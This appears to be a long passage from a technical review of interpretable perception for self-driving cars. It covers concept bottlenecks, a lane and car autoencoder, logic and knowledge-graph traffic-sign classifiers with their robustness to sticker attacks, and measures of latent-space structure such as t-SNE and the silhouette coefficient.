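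In the 2021 paper, Losch and colleagues converted the channels' scores into probabilities with a softmax, but performance fell from 74.7% to 43.0%, so they kept the raw values. The drop also suggests that the later layers use more than the winning concept at each position, including small differences among the weak and negative scores. This is one form of leakage, in which a channel predicts a concept but also carries other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes leakage its central criticism of such designs.

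### Measuring whether a channel can be read

To find out what a channel responds to, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the places where it is active with labelled concepts. The 2021 paper refines this method. It turns a channel into a yes-or-no map $M$ by marking every position above some threshold, and then compares $M$ with the labelled area $L$ of a concept:

$$m=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}+\frac{|\bar M\cap\bar L|}{|\bar M\cup\bar L|}\right)$$

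The bars mark positions outside the map and outside the label. For each channel, the program tries many thresholds and all concepts, counts over the whole dataset, and keeps the best match.

Suppose a dataset had only 100 positions, two of them labelled "head", and a channel marked one of these two and one other. The overlap would be 1/3 for the head and 97/99 for the rest, and the average of the two is 0.66. Including the overlap for the rest keeps small concepts from being at a disadvantage. With plain overlap, the channel trained on hair matched "torso" best, because hair covers few pixels and even a slight error greatly lowers the score.

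A channel that never fires gets about 0.5 for any rare concept, so the scale really begins there. The final score, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC), is the share of channels whose best match exceeds a threshold $\xi$, averaged over all thresholds from 0.5 to 1. For $K$ channels this comes to

$$\text{AUiC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;2m_k-1)$$

Three channels with best matches of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 would contribute 0.8, 0.2 and 0, for an AUiC of 0.33.

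On Broden, a broad collection with 729 concepts, the bottleneck raised the score in the late layers from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. This is a clear improvement, but the score is still low, equivalent to an average best match of about 0.6. For example, the channel trained on hair matches "person" at 0.57 and "hair" at 0.55, and the channel trained on wood matches "wood" at 0.53. These values are all close to the bottom of the scale, though Losch and colleagues present the matches as a success because the right concepts rank at or near the top.

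The AUiC also scores each channel against whichever concept fits it best, even if the channel is named after a different one, so a "hair" channel that responds to the whole person scores well. Scoring every supervised channel only against the concept it is named after would be stricter, and the labels for that exist.

A companion measure, stability, shows how much of the match remains when the threshold changes. After the pyramid module, stability is 0.099 both with and without the bottleneck, on a scale up to 1. A "wheel" channel may therefore match wheels at one well-chosen threshold but respond to other things at lower values. An engineer who reads a moderate score for "wheel" can't be sure that the network has detected a wheel.

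Losch and colleagues also built an unsupervised bottleneck, which needs no concept labels. Training pushes each group of channels towards having only one active channel at any position. A single group of 50 channels after PSPNet's pyramid module, 40 of which were ever active, scored 77.5%, almost the same as the unmodified network. Bottlenecks of this kind reached a stability of about 0.95, and an AUiC of up to roughly 0.6 when the concepts were the Cityscapes classes. The AUiC was this high because the channels mostly anticipate the output, with one for road, one for buildings and so on. An active road channel is easy to read, but it explains very little about why the network labelled an area as road.

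### A construction beacon labelled as a person

The best argument for supervised channels is that they help explain particular mistakes. In 2019, Losch and colleagues found a group of 41 image patches in which the network labels construction beacons as persons with over 90% confidence, when the correct class is traffic sign.

They examined these errors with the bottleneck placed after the pyramid module. The classifier after the bottleneck computes each label from the 70 channels in a 3 by 3 block of positions. They averaged each channel over the nine positions and expressed the result in standard deviations from the channel's mean over the validation images. For the beacons, "skin" is more than four standard deviations above its mean, and "foot" is also unusually high. The classifier's output was reasonable given these values, since an object with skin and feet is usually a person. The error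 comes from the layers before the bottleneck, which probably mistake the colour of the beacons for skin.

Another possible cause, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that none of the 70 concepts is part of a traffic sign, so no channel could directly support the right answer. An engineer might try adding labelled sign parts to the list before collecting thousands of photographs of beacons.

Other mistakes look different in the channels:

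- A person standing between parked cars gets the label "car". Evidence for both is present, but the evidence for a car is stronger.
- A person in a doorway gets the label "building". The channels for leg, torso and foot hardly respond, although the legs are plainly visible, so the information was lost earlier.
- A person's shadow on the road gets the label "person", with strong evidence for "foot".

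Losch and colleagues looked for such patterns by using a program to group similar errors. The groups are less general than one would expect of a pattern. Those for persons contain an average of 32 patches from only 1.3 images, so a typical group shows one spot in one photograph. The beacons come from three images.

A high value for "skin" doesn't prove that the skin concept caused the label. Losch and colleagues tested causation for whole classes by setting all positive values of the related channels to zero. With the bottleneck after the fourth block of the network, removing the car concepts reduced the overlap for cars from 93.9% to 0.0% and for trucks from 81.1% to 5.6%, while buildings lost only one point. Removing the bicycle concepts also lowered the overlap for motorbikes, which share wheels and handlebars with bicycles. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, cars kept an overlap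 of 25.7% after their concepts were removed, so the network could still partly recognise them from the remaining channels.

The classes therefore depend on the channels named after their parts. This does not show that each channel detects the part it is named after, since a "car door" channel that responded to entire cars would produce the same result. Repeating the test on the beacons with only "skin" and "foot" reduced would show whether the label changes.

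The channels can also help a car's software decide when to trust a label. Losch and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate confidence from the concepts alone. Of the 76% of pixels with the highest confidence, 99% were labeled correctly. The network's ordinary output probabilities were a slightly better measure of confidence, but they don't show which evidence is missing.

### Sixteen units for lanes, sixteen for cars

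Plebe and Da Lio (2020), in *On the Road with 16 Neurons*, named groups of units instead of single channels. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The encoder uses four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers to reduce a 256-by-256-pixel image to 128 numbers, called latent units. Unlike the networks described so far, it does not preserve the image's spatial grid, so these units describe the scene as a whole.

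Three decoders read the 128 units. The first receives all of them and reconstructs the picture. The second receives only 16 units and produces a mask of the cars, and the third produces a mask of the lane markings from 16 different units. Each mask has 65,536 positions, so the network must summarise the layout of every visible car or marking in 16 numbers. The other 96 units can encode trees, buildings and light.

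The training loss has four parts:

$$L=E_K+E_V+E_C+E_L$$

$E_V$ is the error in the reconstructed picture, and $E_C$ and $E_L$ are the errors in the car and lane masks. Lane markings cover a tiny share of the pixels, so Plebe and Da Lio weight the mask errors to keep the network from predicting "no lane" everywhere. $E_K$ comes from variational autoencoders. The encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector, and $E_K$ keeps each distribution close to a standard bell curve, so neighbouring points in the latent space tend to decode to similar scenes. The weight of $E_K$ starts low and grows during training, because the latent vectors of an untrained encoder don't yet contain useful information to arrange.

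A second version, the temporal autoencoder, also learns from the order of the frames. It encodes two consecutive frames, and a small recurrent network predicts the latent vector of the third. The decoders turn all three vectors into pictures and masks, and the loss is the sum of the errors. Training favours units that change smoothly because they are easier to predict, even though the loss doesn't directly penalise abrupt changes.

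Plebe and Da Lio measured the effect by dividing a unit's average squared change between consecutive frames by its variance. Two unrelated frames would give a value of about 2. The value fell from 0.297 without the temporal training to 0.180 with it.

### Scores and interpolation

The data come from SYNTHIA, a collection of about 100,000 street images rendered with a game engine. The same drives appear in different seasons, weather and light. The table shows intersection over union in percent.

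| Frames | Cars, single-frame version | Lanes, single-frame version | Cars, temporal version | Lanes, temporal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 78.3 | 64.9 | 83.1 | 71.6 |
| Motorway | 77.6 | 58.4 | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| Sunny | 77.4 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 69.7 |
| Dark or bad weather | 76.8 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| All | 77.0 | 62.8 | 79.9 | 70.6 |

Temporal training improved the results for lanes much more than for cars, especially on motorways. Plebe and Da Lio say lanes scored lower because the markings cover a small area and other objects easily hide them.

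These figures can't show how well the network handles new streets, because Plebe and Da Lio computed them over the entire dataset, 70% of which they had used for training. They also give no result for an ordinary segmentation network on the same images, so the loss of accuracy from encoding the lanes in 16 units is unknown. However, they describe segmentation as a support task that shapes the latent space, and they are mainly interested in predicting future frames.

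To explore that space, they took the latent vectors of two frames and computed five evenly spaced vectors between them. For example, a unit that is 0.6 in one frame and −0.6 in the other takes the values 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 in the new vectors. The decoded pictures change gradually from one scene to the other and look like plausible streets, with cars and markings that fit the scene.

Interpolation changes all 128 units at once, so it doesn't test whether someone can adjust the lanes alone. *Cognitive-inspired Perceptual Model* (2020), a short paper on the same model, says the purpose of the partition is that the concepts "can be manipulated individually". This is partly true by construction, because the car decoder never receives the lane units, so changing them can't affect the car mask. That doesn't show what each of the 16 lane units does, and the preprint of *On the Road with 16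 Neurons* contains no experiment that changes single units or even one group. Varying each lane unit in turn and watching the mask would need no further training. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024) describes a tool that automates this kind of test, though for an autoencoder that helps to steer a car.

Plebe and Da Lio come closest to testing the partition when they compare one scene in four kinds of light. Ideally, only the 96 general units would change. The car and lane units stay almost the same in the temporal version but change considerably in the single-frame version. The comparison is encouraging, but they judged it by eye from plots of a single scene.

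### A readable channel and a labelled group

Losch's channels and Plebe's groups both count as named concepts, but an engineer can learn more from Losch's names. If the "skin" channel is four standard deviations above its mean, the engineer has a hypothesis about the error at that position. If the seventh lane unit is at −1.3, the engineer knows only that the value relates to lanes, and it could reflect the road's curvature, the car's position between the markings or a mixture of both.

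The training doesn't push the lane units to be more specific. Replacing the 16 units with 16 different mixtures of them, and adjusting the first layer of each decoder to undo the mixing, would leave all pictures, masks and reconstruction errors unchanged. The variational term may favour some mixtures over others, but it doesn't attach a meaning to any of them. In a semantic bottleneck, the same mixing would break the match between the channels and their labels.

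Even the group's name is only partly reliable. The lane mask is guaranteed to come from these 16 units, but the units can also contain information about other things. A car that hides a marking changes the lane mask, so the units must contain some information about cars.

Plebe's design has the practical advantage of needing only ordinary segmentation masks, while semantic bottlenecks need someone to outline wheels, doors and feet in thousands of photographs. *Improving trustworthiness of deep learning via inspectable and robust representations* (Losch, 2024), the dissertation that grew out of this work, still relied on pixel-level concept labels in all its bottleneck studies, according to its abstract.

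### Little work on streets since then

Concept bottlenecks have become popular since 2020, but their main use is labelling whole images, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). It also notes that models trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP, have made hand-made concept labels unnecessary. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still treats the loss of accuracy as an open problem. It rejects the common remedy of adding unnamed channels beside the concepts, because the network can then bypass the concepts. Instead, it uses an opaque network as a teacher for the step from concepts to classes.

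Some of this research is moving back towards maps. *Show and Tell* (2025) computes a map for every concept with the same kind of layer as Losch's, a weighted sum at each position, and trains the layer to match similarity scores between images and concepts. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests how well such maps outline objects in ImageNet photographs and reaches a mean intersection over union of 60.2%, against 57.1% for the method it builds on. Training a street-segmentation network with these labels, which take less work to produce, looks like the obvious next experiment, but nobody seems to have published one.

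There is little work on interpretable lane detection, and so far no interpretable network with results on real roads. Plebe's autoencoder is the only lane network in Kuznietsov's survey, and there is no sign of a successor from 2025 or 2026. The autoencoder marks painted lines in rendered images, but it doesn't identify which lane the car is in or where a lane continues when the paint has worn away.

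## Traffic-sign and road-scene experiments with rules and knowledge graphs

Regulations define traffic signs by features that a person can list. In Germany, a white disc with a red border prohibits or limits something, a white triangle with a red border warns of a danger, and a blue disc gives an order. The symbol or number inside identifies the specific sign. Although no regulation defines what a pedestrian looks like, an engineer can write down the defining features of each sign class before seeing any training images.

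Researchers have used rules and knowledge graphs in the decision itself, the training loss and the arrangement of the latent space. They tend to claim that this improves accuracy, helps with unfamiliar images and makes the decision readable, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### A learned rule for stop signs

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) uses it to recognise stop signs.

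Their program first turns a photograph into a list of facts. It removes the background, marks the areas that fall within fixed colour ranges, traces their outlines and approximates each outline by a polygon. EasyOCR, a ready-made text reader, looks for words and numbers. The program doesn't extract symbols such as arrows or animals, which Chaghazardi and colleagues leave for later. They give these facts for one sign of each kind:

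| | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red, white | red, white |
| Shape | octagon | circle |
| Content | a word close to "stop" | the number 30 |

The learner then receives these facts as background knowledge $B$, together with positive and negative examples $E$. It looks for a hypothesis $H$ that, combined with the facts, logically implies the examples:

$$B\wedge H\models E$$

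Chaghazardi and colleagues tried two learners, Aleph and Metagol, and both found the same rule:

$$\text{stop sign}(A)\ \leftarrow\ \text{has word}(A,W)\ \wedge\ \text{closely matches}(W,\text{stop})$$

A sign $A$ is a stop sign if it contains a word $W$ and $W$ closely matches "stop". To classify a new photograph, the program extracts facts from it and checks whether both conditions hold.

The rule for stop signs uses neither colour nor shape, although Chaghazardi and colleagues describe their method as using both and it does extract them. Its word test requires at least three letters in common with "stop", so "top" passes and, taken literally, the test would also accept "shop" and "post". The rule would therefore classify a blue square with the word "top" as a stop sign but miss a red octagon from Quebec, where the signs read "arrêt".

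The training images explain much of this. According to a companion paper, *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023), the training set has ten stop signs, ten signs for a speed limit of 45 and ten other signs, all from Wikimedia Commons. If no other sign in the set has a similar word, the word alone is enough to separate the classes. A rule that used only the octagon would be shorter, and Aleph normally selects shorter rules, so the shape detection may have failed on some of the photographs. Neither paper reports how often the extraction is correct.

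An engineer can find these weaknesses by reading the rule, which is an advantage over an ordinary network. Adding a few shop signs to the negative examples would probably force the learner to include shape in the rule.

Metagol reached 100% accuracy on the remaining images after training on one stop sign and one other sign. Aleph reached about 65% with two of each and needed eight of each to reach 100%. These are averages over a hundred random draws from the same small collection. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 20 independent images could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Learning from a single pair is also less impressive because EasyOCR is a neural network that others had already trained to read.

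### Attacks meant for other classifiers

Chaghazardi and colleagues then tested the rule on stop signs that other researchers had altered to fool neural networks. One method, RP2, adds stickers or printed patterns that make a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The other, AdvCam, makes the changes look like natural stains, and in one case a classifier labelled the result a barber shop. The table gives the percentage of altered stop signs that each system recognised.

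| Alteration | Ordinary network, first paper | Ordinary network, companion paper | Siamese network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| RP2, graffiti | 0 | 0 | 35.9 | 100 |
| RP2, art | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AdvCam | 66.6 | 83.3 | 47.5 | 100 |

The ordinary network learned from tens of thousands of German signs. The Siamese network, which judges whether two images show the same thing, is the fairer comparison because it learned from 18 images.

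RP2 and AdvCam were designed to fool networks that classify the whole sign. Neither attack targeted the colour ranges, the outline tracing or EasyOCR, and neither needed to make the word "stop" illegible. The results show that such alterations don't transfer to a text reader, but they don't support the claim that the method is "fully robust against adversarial attacks". An attacker who knew the rule could cover two letters or design a pattern against EasyOCR. The test sets may also have been very small. Neither paper gives their size, but 83.3% would fit five images out of six, and 6.6% would fit one out of fifteen.

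A theoretical result from 2025 describes the same weakness more generally. It concerns neural probabilistic circuits, which Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, introduced for classifying images by their attributes. A neural network estimates the probability of each value of each attribute, for example that the colour is red. A circuit of sums and products, which can encode rules written by hand or learned from data, then combines them into the probability of a class $y$ for an image $x$:

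$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}P(y\mid a)\prod_k P(a_k\mid x)$$

The sum runs over all combinations $a$ of attribute values. In an invented example, the network gives red 90% and blue 10%, and circle 80% and triangle 20%. If every red circle is a prohibition, every red triangle a warning and every blue circle an order, the probabilities are 72% for a prohibition, 18% for a warning and 8% for an order. The remaining 2% is for blue triangles, which match no class. A person can follow every step after the network predicts the attributes.

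Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than the sum of the shifts it causes in the individual attributes. The circuit adds no weakness of its own, so the model's robustness depends on the network that recognises the attributes. By the same reasoning, the logic in the stop-sign rule adds no weakness, and the rule's robustness depends on EasyOCR.

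Chen and Zhao also propose a more tolerant version, which still accepts a combination if up to $r$ attributes are wrong:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. If all classes differ in at least three attributes, the model can tolerate one error. In their experiments, this version resisted three types of attack better than other concept-based classifiers. Traffic signs leave little room for it, though. Two speed limits differ only in the number, so $d$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.

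### Rules as a penalty during training

In later work, the Surrey group moved the rules out of the decision and into the training. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, train an ordinary convolutional network to predict three things from each image: the class of the sign, its shape and its colour. Aleph supplies one rule per class, such as that a no-passing sign is red and circular. For each rule, the training program takes the three probabilities that the rule involves and keeps the smallest, and the penalty depends on the rule that fits best:

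$$L_{\text{logic}}=1-\max_{\text{rules}}\ \min\big(P_{\text{class}},\,P_{\text{shape}},\,P_{\text{colour}}\big)$$

In the paper's example, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "no passing", 0.7 to "circle" and 0.9 to "red". The smallest is 0.7, so the penalty is 0.3 if no other rule fits better. A second version multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.50 and a penalty of 0.50.

This penalty is low whenever the three outputs agree, even if they are wrong. If the network confidently classified a stop sign as a red, circular no-passing sign, the penalty would be close to zero, and only the usual loss for wrong labels would correct the mistake. Every German speed-limit sign is also red and circular, so the rule couldn't identify the class by itself.

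The experiment uses 11 kinds of German traffic sign, with 150 training images each, and averages the results over ten training runs. On normal stop signs, the version with the minimum was slightly better than the same network without the penalty. On stop signs from five attack collections, which include stickers, dirt and shadows, it was clearly better than that network, and it beat the version with the product on all five. Chaghazardi and colleagues show these results only in charts. The baseline apparently has the same three outputs, so the improvement probably comes from the penalty rather than the extra labels.

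Penalizing rule violations during training makes them less likely but cannot rule them out, so the trained network can still report a speed limit and an octagon for the same image. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, therefore overstates their effect when it describes them as ensuring that outputs remain consistent with the rules. The car's software could use a contradiction between outputs as a warning. But the network computes the class without using any rule, so its decision is no easier to interpret than without the penalty.

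### A knowledge graph as trainer

Unlike rules about single signs, a knowledge graph can represent how signs relate to one another. In *Learning Visual Models using a Knowledge Graph as a Trainer*, Monka, Halilaj and colleagues (2021) built one from published road-sign standards, without using any images. Each sign is a node with links for its shape, colour and icon. The graph holds 101 individual entries, matching the number of sign classes in their two datasets (43 German and 58 Chinese).

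A separate network, trained to sort the nodes into five groups such as "prohibitory" and "warning", converts each node into a vector of 300 numbers. Signs that share many properties get similar vectors. These vectors stay fixed while the image network, a ResNet-50, learns to map images to points near them. *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) describes a different arrangement, the graph as a "reviewer", in which the graph receives the image network's latent representations as input.

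For an image $i$, let $h_i$ be the graph vector of its class, $z_j$ the vector that the image network computes for image $j$, and $P_i$ the other images of the same class in the training batch. The loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(h_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant $\tau$ is 0.5 in the experiments.

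Take three signs and invented graph vectors with only two numbers: (1, 0) for a speed limit, (0.8, 0.6) for no passing and (−0.6, 0.8) for a bend warning. The first two are close because both are discs with a red border. Now suppose that $i$ is a picture of a speed limit and that the rest of the batch is one picture of each sign:

| Image | Vector from the image network | Similarity to the speed-limit node | exp(similarity/0.5) |
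|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 3.32 |
| No passing | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 4.95 |
| Bend warning | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.30 |

The speed limit's share of the total is 3.32/8.57, or 39%, and the loss is 0.95. The network has placed this image nearer to "no passing" than to its own node. If training moves the image to (1, 0), the speed limit's share rises to 58% and the loss falls to 0.54. The no-passing image accounts for most of the remaining loss, because its node is close to the speed limit's and the graph vectors are fixed.

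Finally, Monka and colleagues freeze the image network's feature extraction and train a linear layer on top of it to predict the class. The network therefore doesn't use the graph when it classifies an image. The graph's vectors aren't readable either, since none of the 300 numbers stands for a property such as "octagonal" or "red".

### From German to Chinese signs

On German test images, the network reached 96.9% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same ResNet-50 trained in the usual way. The advantage was much larger on Chinese signs, both without any Chinese training images and after further training on some of them:

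| Chinese images used in training | Advantage of the graph-trained network, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 58 (one per class) | 12.2 |
| 290 (five per class) | 13.8 |
| 416 | 11.2 |
| 2,083 | 10.7 |
| 4,165 (all) | 5.9 |

After training on all the Chinese images, the graph-trained network scored 88.1%. Its accuracy on German signs fell from 96.9% to 60.7%, a smaller drop than the ordinary network's fall from 96.1% to 49.5%.

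A plausible explanation is that the graph links Chinese warning signs, which are yellow triangles with a black border, to the same shape and group as German ones, which are white with a red border. But the experiment on signs doesn't show that the content of the graph matters, because Monka and colleagues changed the loss and the class vectors together. Their other comparison, a network trained with a similar loss but no graph, is a poor control because it reached only 41.9% on the German signs. The experiment lacks a run with the same loss and random class vectors.

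Monka and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on everyday objects that gives some idea of how much the graph contributes. They trained on photographs and tested on sketches, where the ordinary network scored 12.3%. Class vectors from GloVe, which represents words by how people use them in text, raised this to 24.3%, and vectors from a knowledge graph raised it to 27.7%. GloVe therefore provided about three quarters of the gain achieved with the graph.

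*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces LAMDA, which aligns a sign classifier with two fixed sets of prototypes, one computed from written descriptions of the signs and the other from their names. In the reported experiments, LAMDA was the only one of ten methods to improve robustness against every attack tested, on every dataset and with every feature extractor. It also improved accuracy on unaltered images in seven of eight settings, whereas the usual defence, training on attacked images, tends to reduce it. Like Monka's graph, the prototypes affect only training and do not change how the finished network computes its output.

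### Accuracy, transfer and readability

| Sign classifier | Familiar images | New or attacked images | Does the decision use the readable knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 100% on a tiny collection | 100%, with attacks meant for other networks | yes, after extraction |
| Rule as a penalty | marginally better | clearly better | no |
| Knowledge graph as trainer | 0.8 points better | 5.9 to 13.8 points better | no |
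| LAMDA | better in 7 of 8 settings | better under every attack tried | no |

The evidence that knowledge helps with unfamiliar images is strongest for networks whose decisions remain opaque and weakest for the classifier with the readable decision, because the opaque networks had much larger tests. A rule over shape, colour and text could be evaluated on the same tests. Monka and colleagues hope that graph-based training will lead to more interpretable models, but they don't test whether it does.

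An ordinary network already classifies about 96% of German traffic signs correctly, so a rule that only restates what a stop sign looks like can't add much accuracy on familiar images. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe their probabilistic circuits as competitive with ordinary networks on four image datasets, which suggests that a model can base its decisions on named attributes without losing much accuracy. However, their last training stage adjusts the attribute network and the circuit together, which could slightly change what the attribute "red" represents. Losch avoided this in his semantic bottlenecks by freezing the concept layer.

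*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (2024) uses a separate module for each concept, such as a round shape, a red border or the digit 2, and combines their outputs into a class such as "speed limit 120". An engineer could test or replace the module for a single digit. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes CTSU, a set of 5,000 sign images with boxes drawn around text, 46 kinds of symbol and 8 kinds of arrowhead. Its symbol labels would fill the gap that Chaghazardi and colleagues left in their extraction.

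Much of the newest work on signs produces sentences instead of formal rules. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a version of the image-text model CLIP names the sign, and a second model, LLaVA, writes the traffic rule from the image and a short description of the scene. For a bicycle-lane sign, it writes that motor vehicles may not use the lane. The sentence tells a driver what the sign requires but not why CLIP chose that class, and LLaVA could write a correct rule for a sign that CLIP got wrong. *SignReasoner* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model to describe a sign's colours, shapes and patterns and then explain its meaning. The description would be a readable step only if the model's answer depended on it. This would need to be tested, for example by changing "blue" to "red" in the description and checking whether the answer changes.

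### Graphs of whole road scenes

A knowledge graph can record what a road scene contains and how its parts relate. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, built one from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The graph covers 850 drives of 20 seconds each, divided into 34,149 moments, and contains almost six million statements, for example that a certain car takes part in a "parked car" event.

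They turned the graph into vectors with two existing methods. The one that worked more consistently, TransE, represents a statement as an addition. If $h$ is the vector of a car, $r$ that of the relation "takes part in" and $t$ that of the event, training aims for

$$h+r\approx t$$

In a made-up example, a car at (2, 1) plus a relation at (1, −1) should lead to an event near (3, 0). Scenes with similar contents then end up close together. The two scenes in the closest pair that Oltramari and colleagues found among different drives look different, but one has a row of barriers and the other a row of stopped cars.

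Oltramari and colleagues build the graph from objects and events that annotators had already labelled, without using any images. The graph neither constrains the training of an image network nor checks its output. The work doesn't recognise anything in a picture, although Kuznietsov and colleagues list it among interpretable perception methods. The chapter opens its section on driving with the Uber crash of 2018, in which the car classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A graph built from correct labels would not have helped with those misclassifications. The chapter's claim of performance comparable to the state of the art is based on a separate experiment with a language model that answers multiple-choice questions.

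The method may still be useful for finding test cases. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests using it to find situations that are similar but look different, as an input for classifying dangerous situations. If a car had trouble with the row of barriers, an engineer could also retrieve the row of stopped cars.

Most work from 2026 still adds the graph after perception. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) describes a new graph for the same dataset, meant to help predict what other vehicles will do. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026), a program converts perception results into facts about vehicles, lanes and movements, and logical rules then determine which vehicles pose a risk to one another. A person can check each of these steps, but they all depend on perception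 having found the right objects.

*KLDrive* (2026) comes closer to correcting perception. It treats a graph built from one detector's final decisions as fragile, so it collects candidate objects from several detectors. It then chooses a set of candidates that has strong evidence, few duplicates and consistent positions over time, and that forms a plausible scene. This could remove a nonexistent pedestrian that only one detector reports for a single frame, but it can't recover a real pedestrian whom every detector misses, because that pedestrian never becomes a candidate.

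## Measurements of the structured latent space

Feifel trains his pedestrian detectors to place pedestrians or body parts close to reference vectors in the latent space, and the background far from those vectors. The miss rate can't show whether training achieved this, because an ordinary detector finds pedestrians without this arrangement. He therefore measured the arrangement on validation images, for the prototypes of PPD and the body-part vectors of CPD.

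### Distances to the reference vectors

The simplest check is to plot how far pedestrians and background lie from each reference vector. For PPD, Feifel compared the squared distances of correctly detected pedestrian centres with those of randomly sampled positions outside all pedestrian boxes. The two distributions separate clearly for all four prototypes, and he concludes that the latent space is structured.

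However, nearly all these distances lie between 2.42 and 2.44, so a pedestrian centre is less than 1% closer to a prototype than the background is. Normalisation makes this difference usable, but neither group is near a prototype, even though the cluster loss was supposed to pull pedestrians towards one. Two pedestrians at a squared distance of 2.42 from the same prototype could in principle lie on opposite sides of it, twice as far from each other as from the prototype. The plot supports the claim that a distance threshold separates pedestrians from background, but not the claim that pedestrians cluster tightly around the prototypes.

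The plot also leaves out missed pedestrians. PPD detects people by their distance to the prototypes, so a sample of correct detections is biased towards distances at which the network detects people.

The check for CPD is fairer in this respect because it includes every labelled body-part position, whether or not the network recognised it. The distances run from 0 to about 1.5, and the body parts are well separated from the background. The baseline has an ordinary output layer for body parts and no concept vectors, so Feifel averaged its latent representations of each part to get a centre. Distances to these centres run up to about 15, and the body parts overlap heavily with the background.

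### A probable slip in the 2021 paper

Feifel and colleagues had already made a similar check for CSPP, the predecessor of PPD. They expect prototypes to lie closer to detected pedestrians than to the background, but when describing a set of boxplots, they write that the prototypes are generally closer to the background.

The sentence most likely uses the wrong word, because the boxplots show similarities, not distances. Smaller similarities to the background would be consistent with the expectation, with both loss terms and with the caption of another figure, which describes detected pedestrians as close to the prototypes. The next sentence, which attributes small distances to missed pedestrians and false alarms, may contain the same mistake. The miss rate can't confirm this, because a last layer with negative weights could also detect pedestrians by their large distance from the prototypes.

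The plotted similarities run from about 0.1 to 0.7. Under CSPP's formula, these correspond to distances from about 9.5 down to 1, and an exact match would have a similarity of 9.21. So here too, pedestrians are at best relatively close to the prototypes.

### How a t-SNE map can mislead

A latent representation in these detectors has 256 numbers, too many to plot directly. Feifel and colleagues reduced the representations from 16 validation images to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). In the map, detected pedestrians cluster around the prototypes, the background lies further out, and missed pedestrians and false alarms lie in between.

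t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each point $z_i$, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

It then arranges the points in the plane to give similar probabilities. The program chooses each point's width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets in advance.

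Suppose a point has three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. If the distances were 10, 20 and 30, the program would set the width to 10 and get the same probabilities. A tight group and a loose group can therefore look equally tight on the map.

t-SNE tends to draw a prototype beside its nearest neighbours even if it is far from every pedestrian, so a prototype's place in the middle of a group doesn't show that it is close to that group in the latent space. The gaps between groups are just as hard to interpret, because t-SNE can produce apparent groups from random data when the neighbourhood setting is small, and the layout can change with the random starting positions. The paper reports neither the setting nor a second run.

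Feifel and colleagues reasonably suggest using the map to look for dense groups of errors. An engineer could inspect the images that produced such a group and then check the distances in the full latent space.

### The silhouette coefficient

A numerical score avoids the distortions of a map. Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette coefficient in 1987. For each point, it compares the average distance $a$ to the other members of its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

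$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max\{a,b\}}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose three head representations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and two arm representations lie at 5 and 7. The head at 1 has an average distance of 1 to the other heads and 5 to the arms, so it scores (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. The average score over all five points is 0.67.

Suppose there are also two background points, at 3 and 30. They have nothing in common and lie far apart, so both get negative scores, and the overall average falls to 0.33 even though the heads and arms haven't moved. Feifel says he adapted the measure because CPD doesn't train the background to form a group, so its scatter shouldn't lower the network's score.

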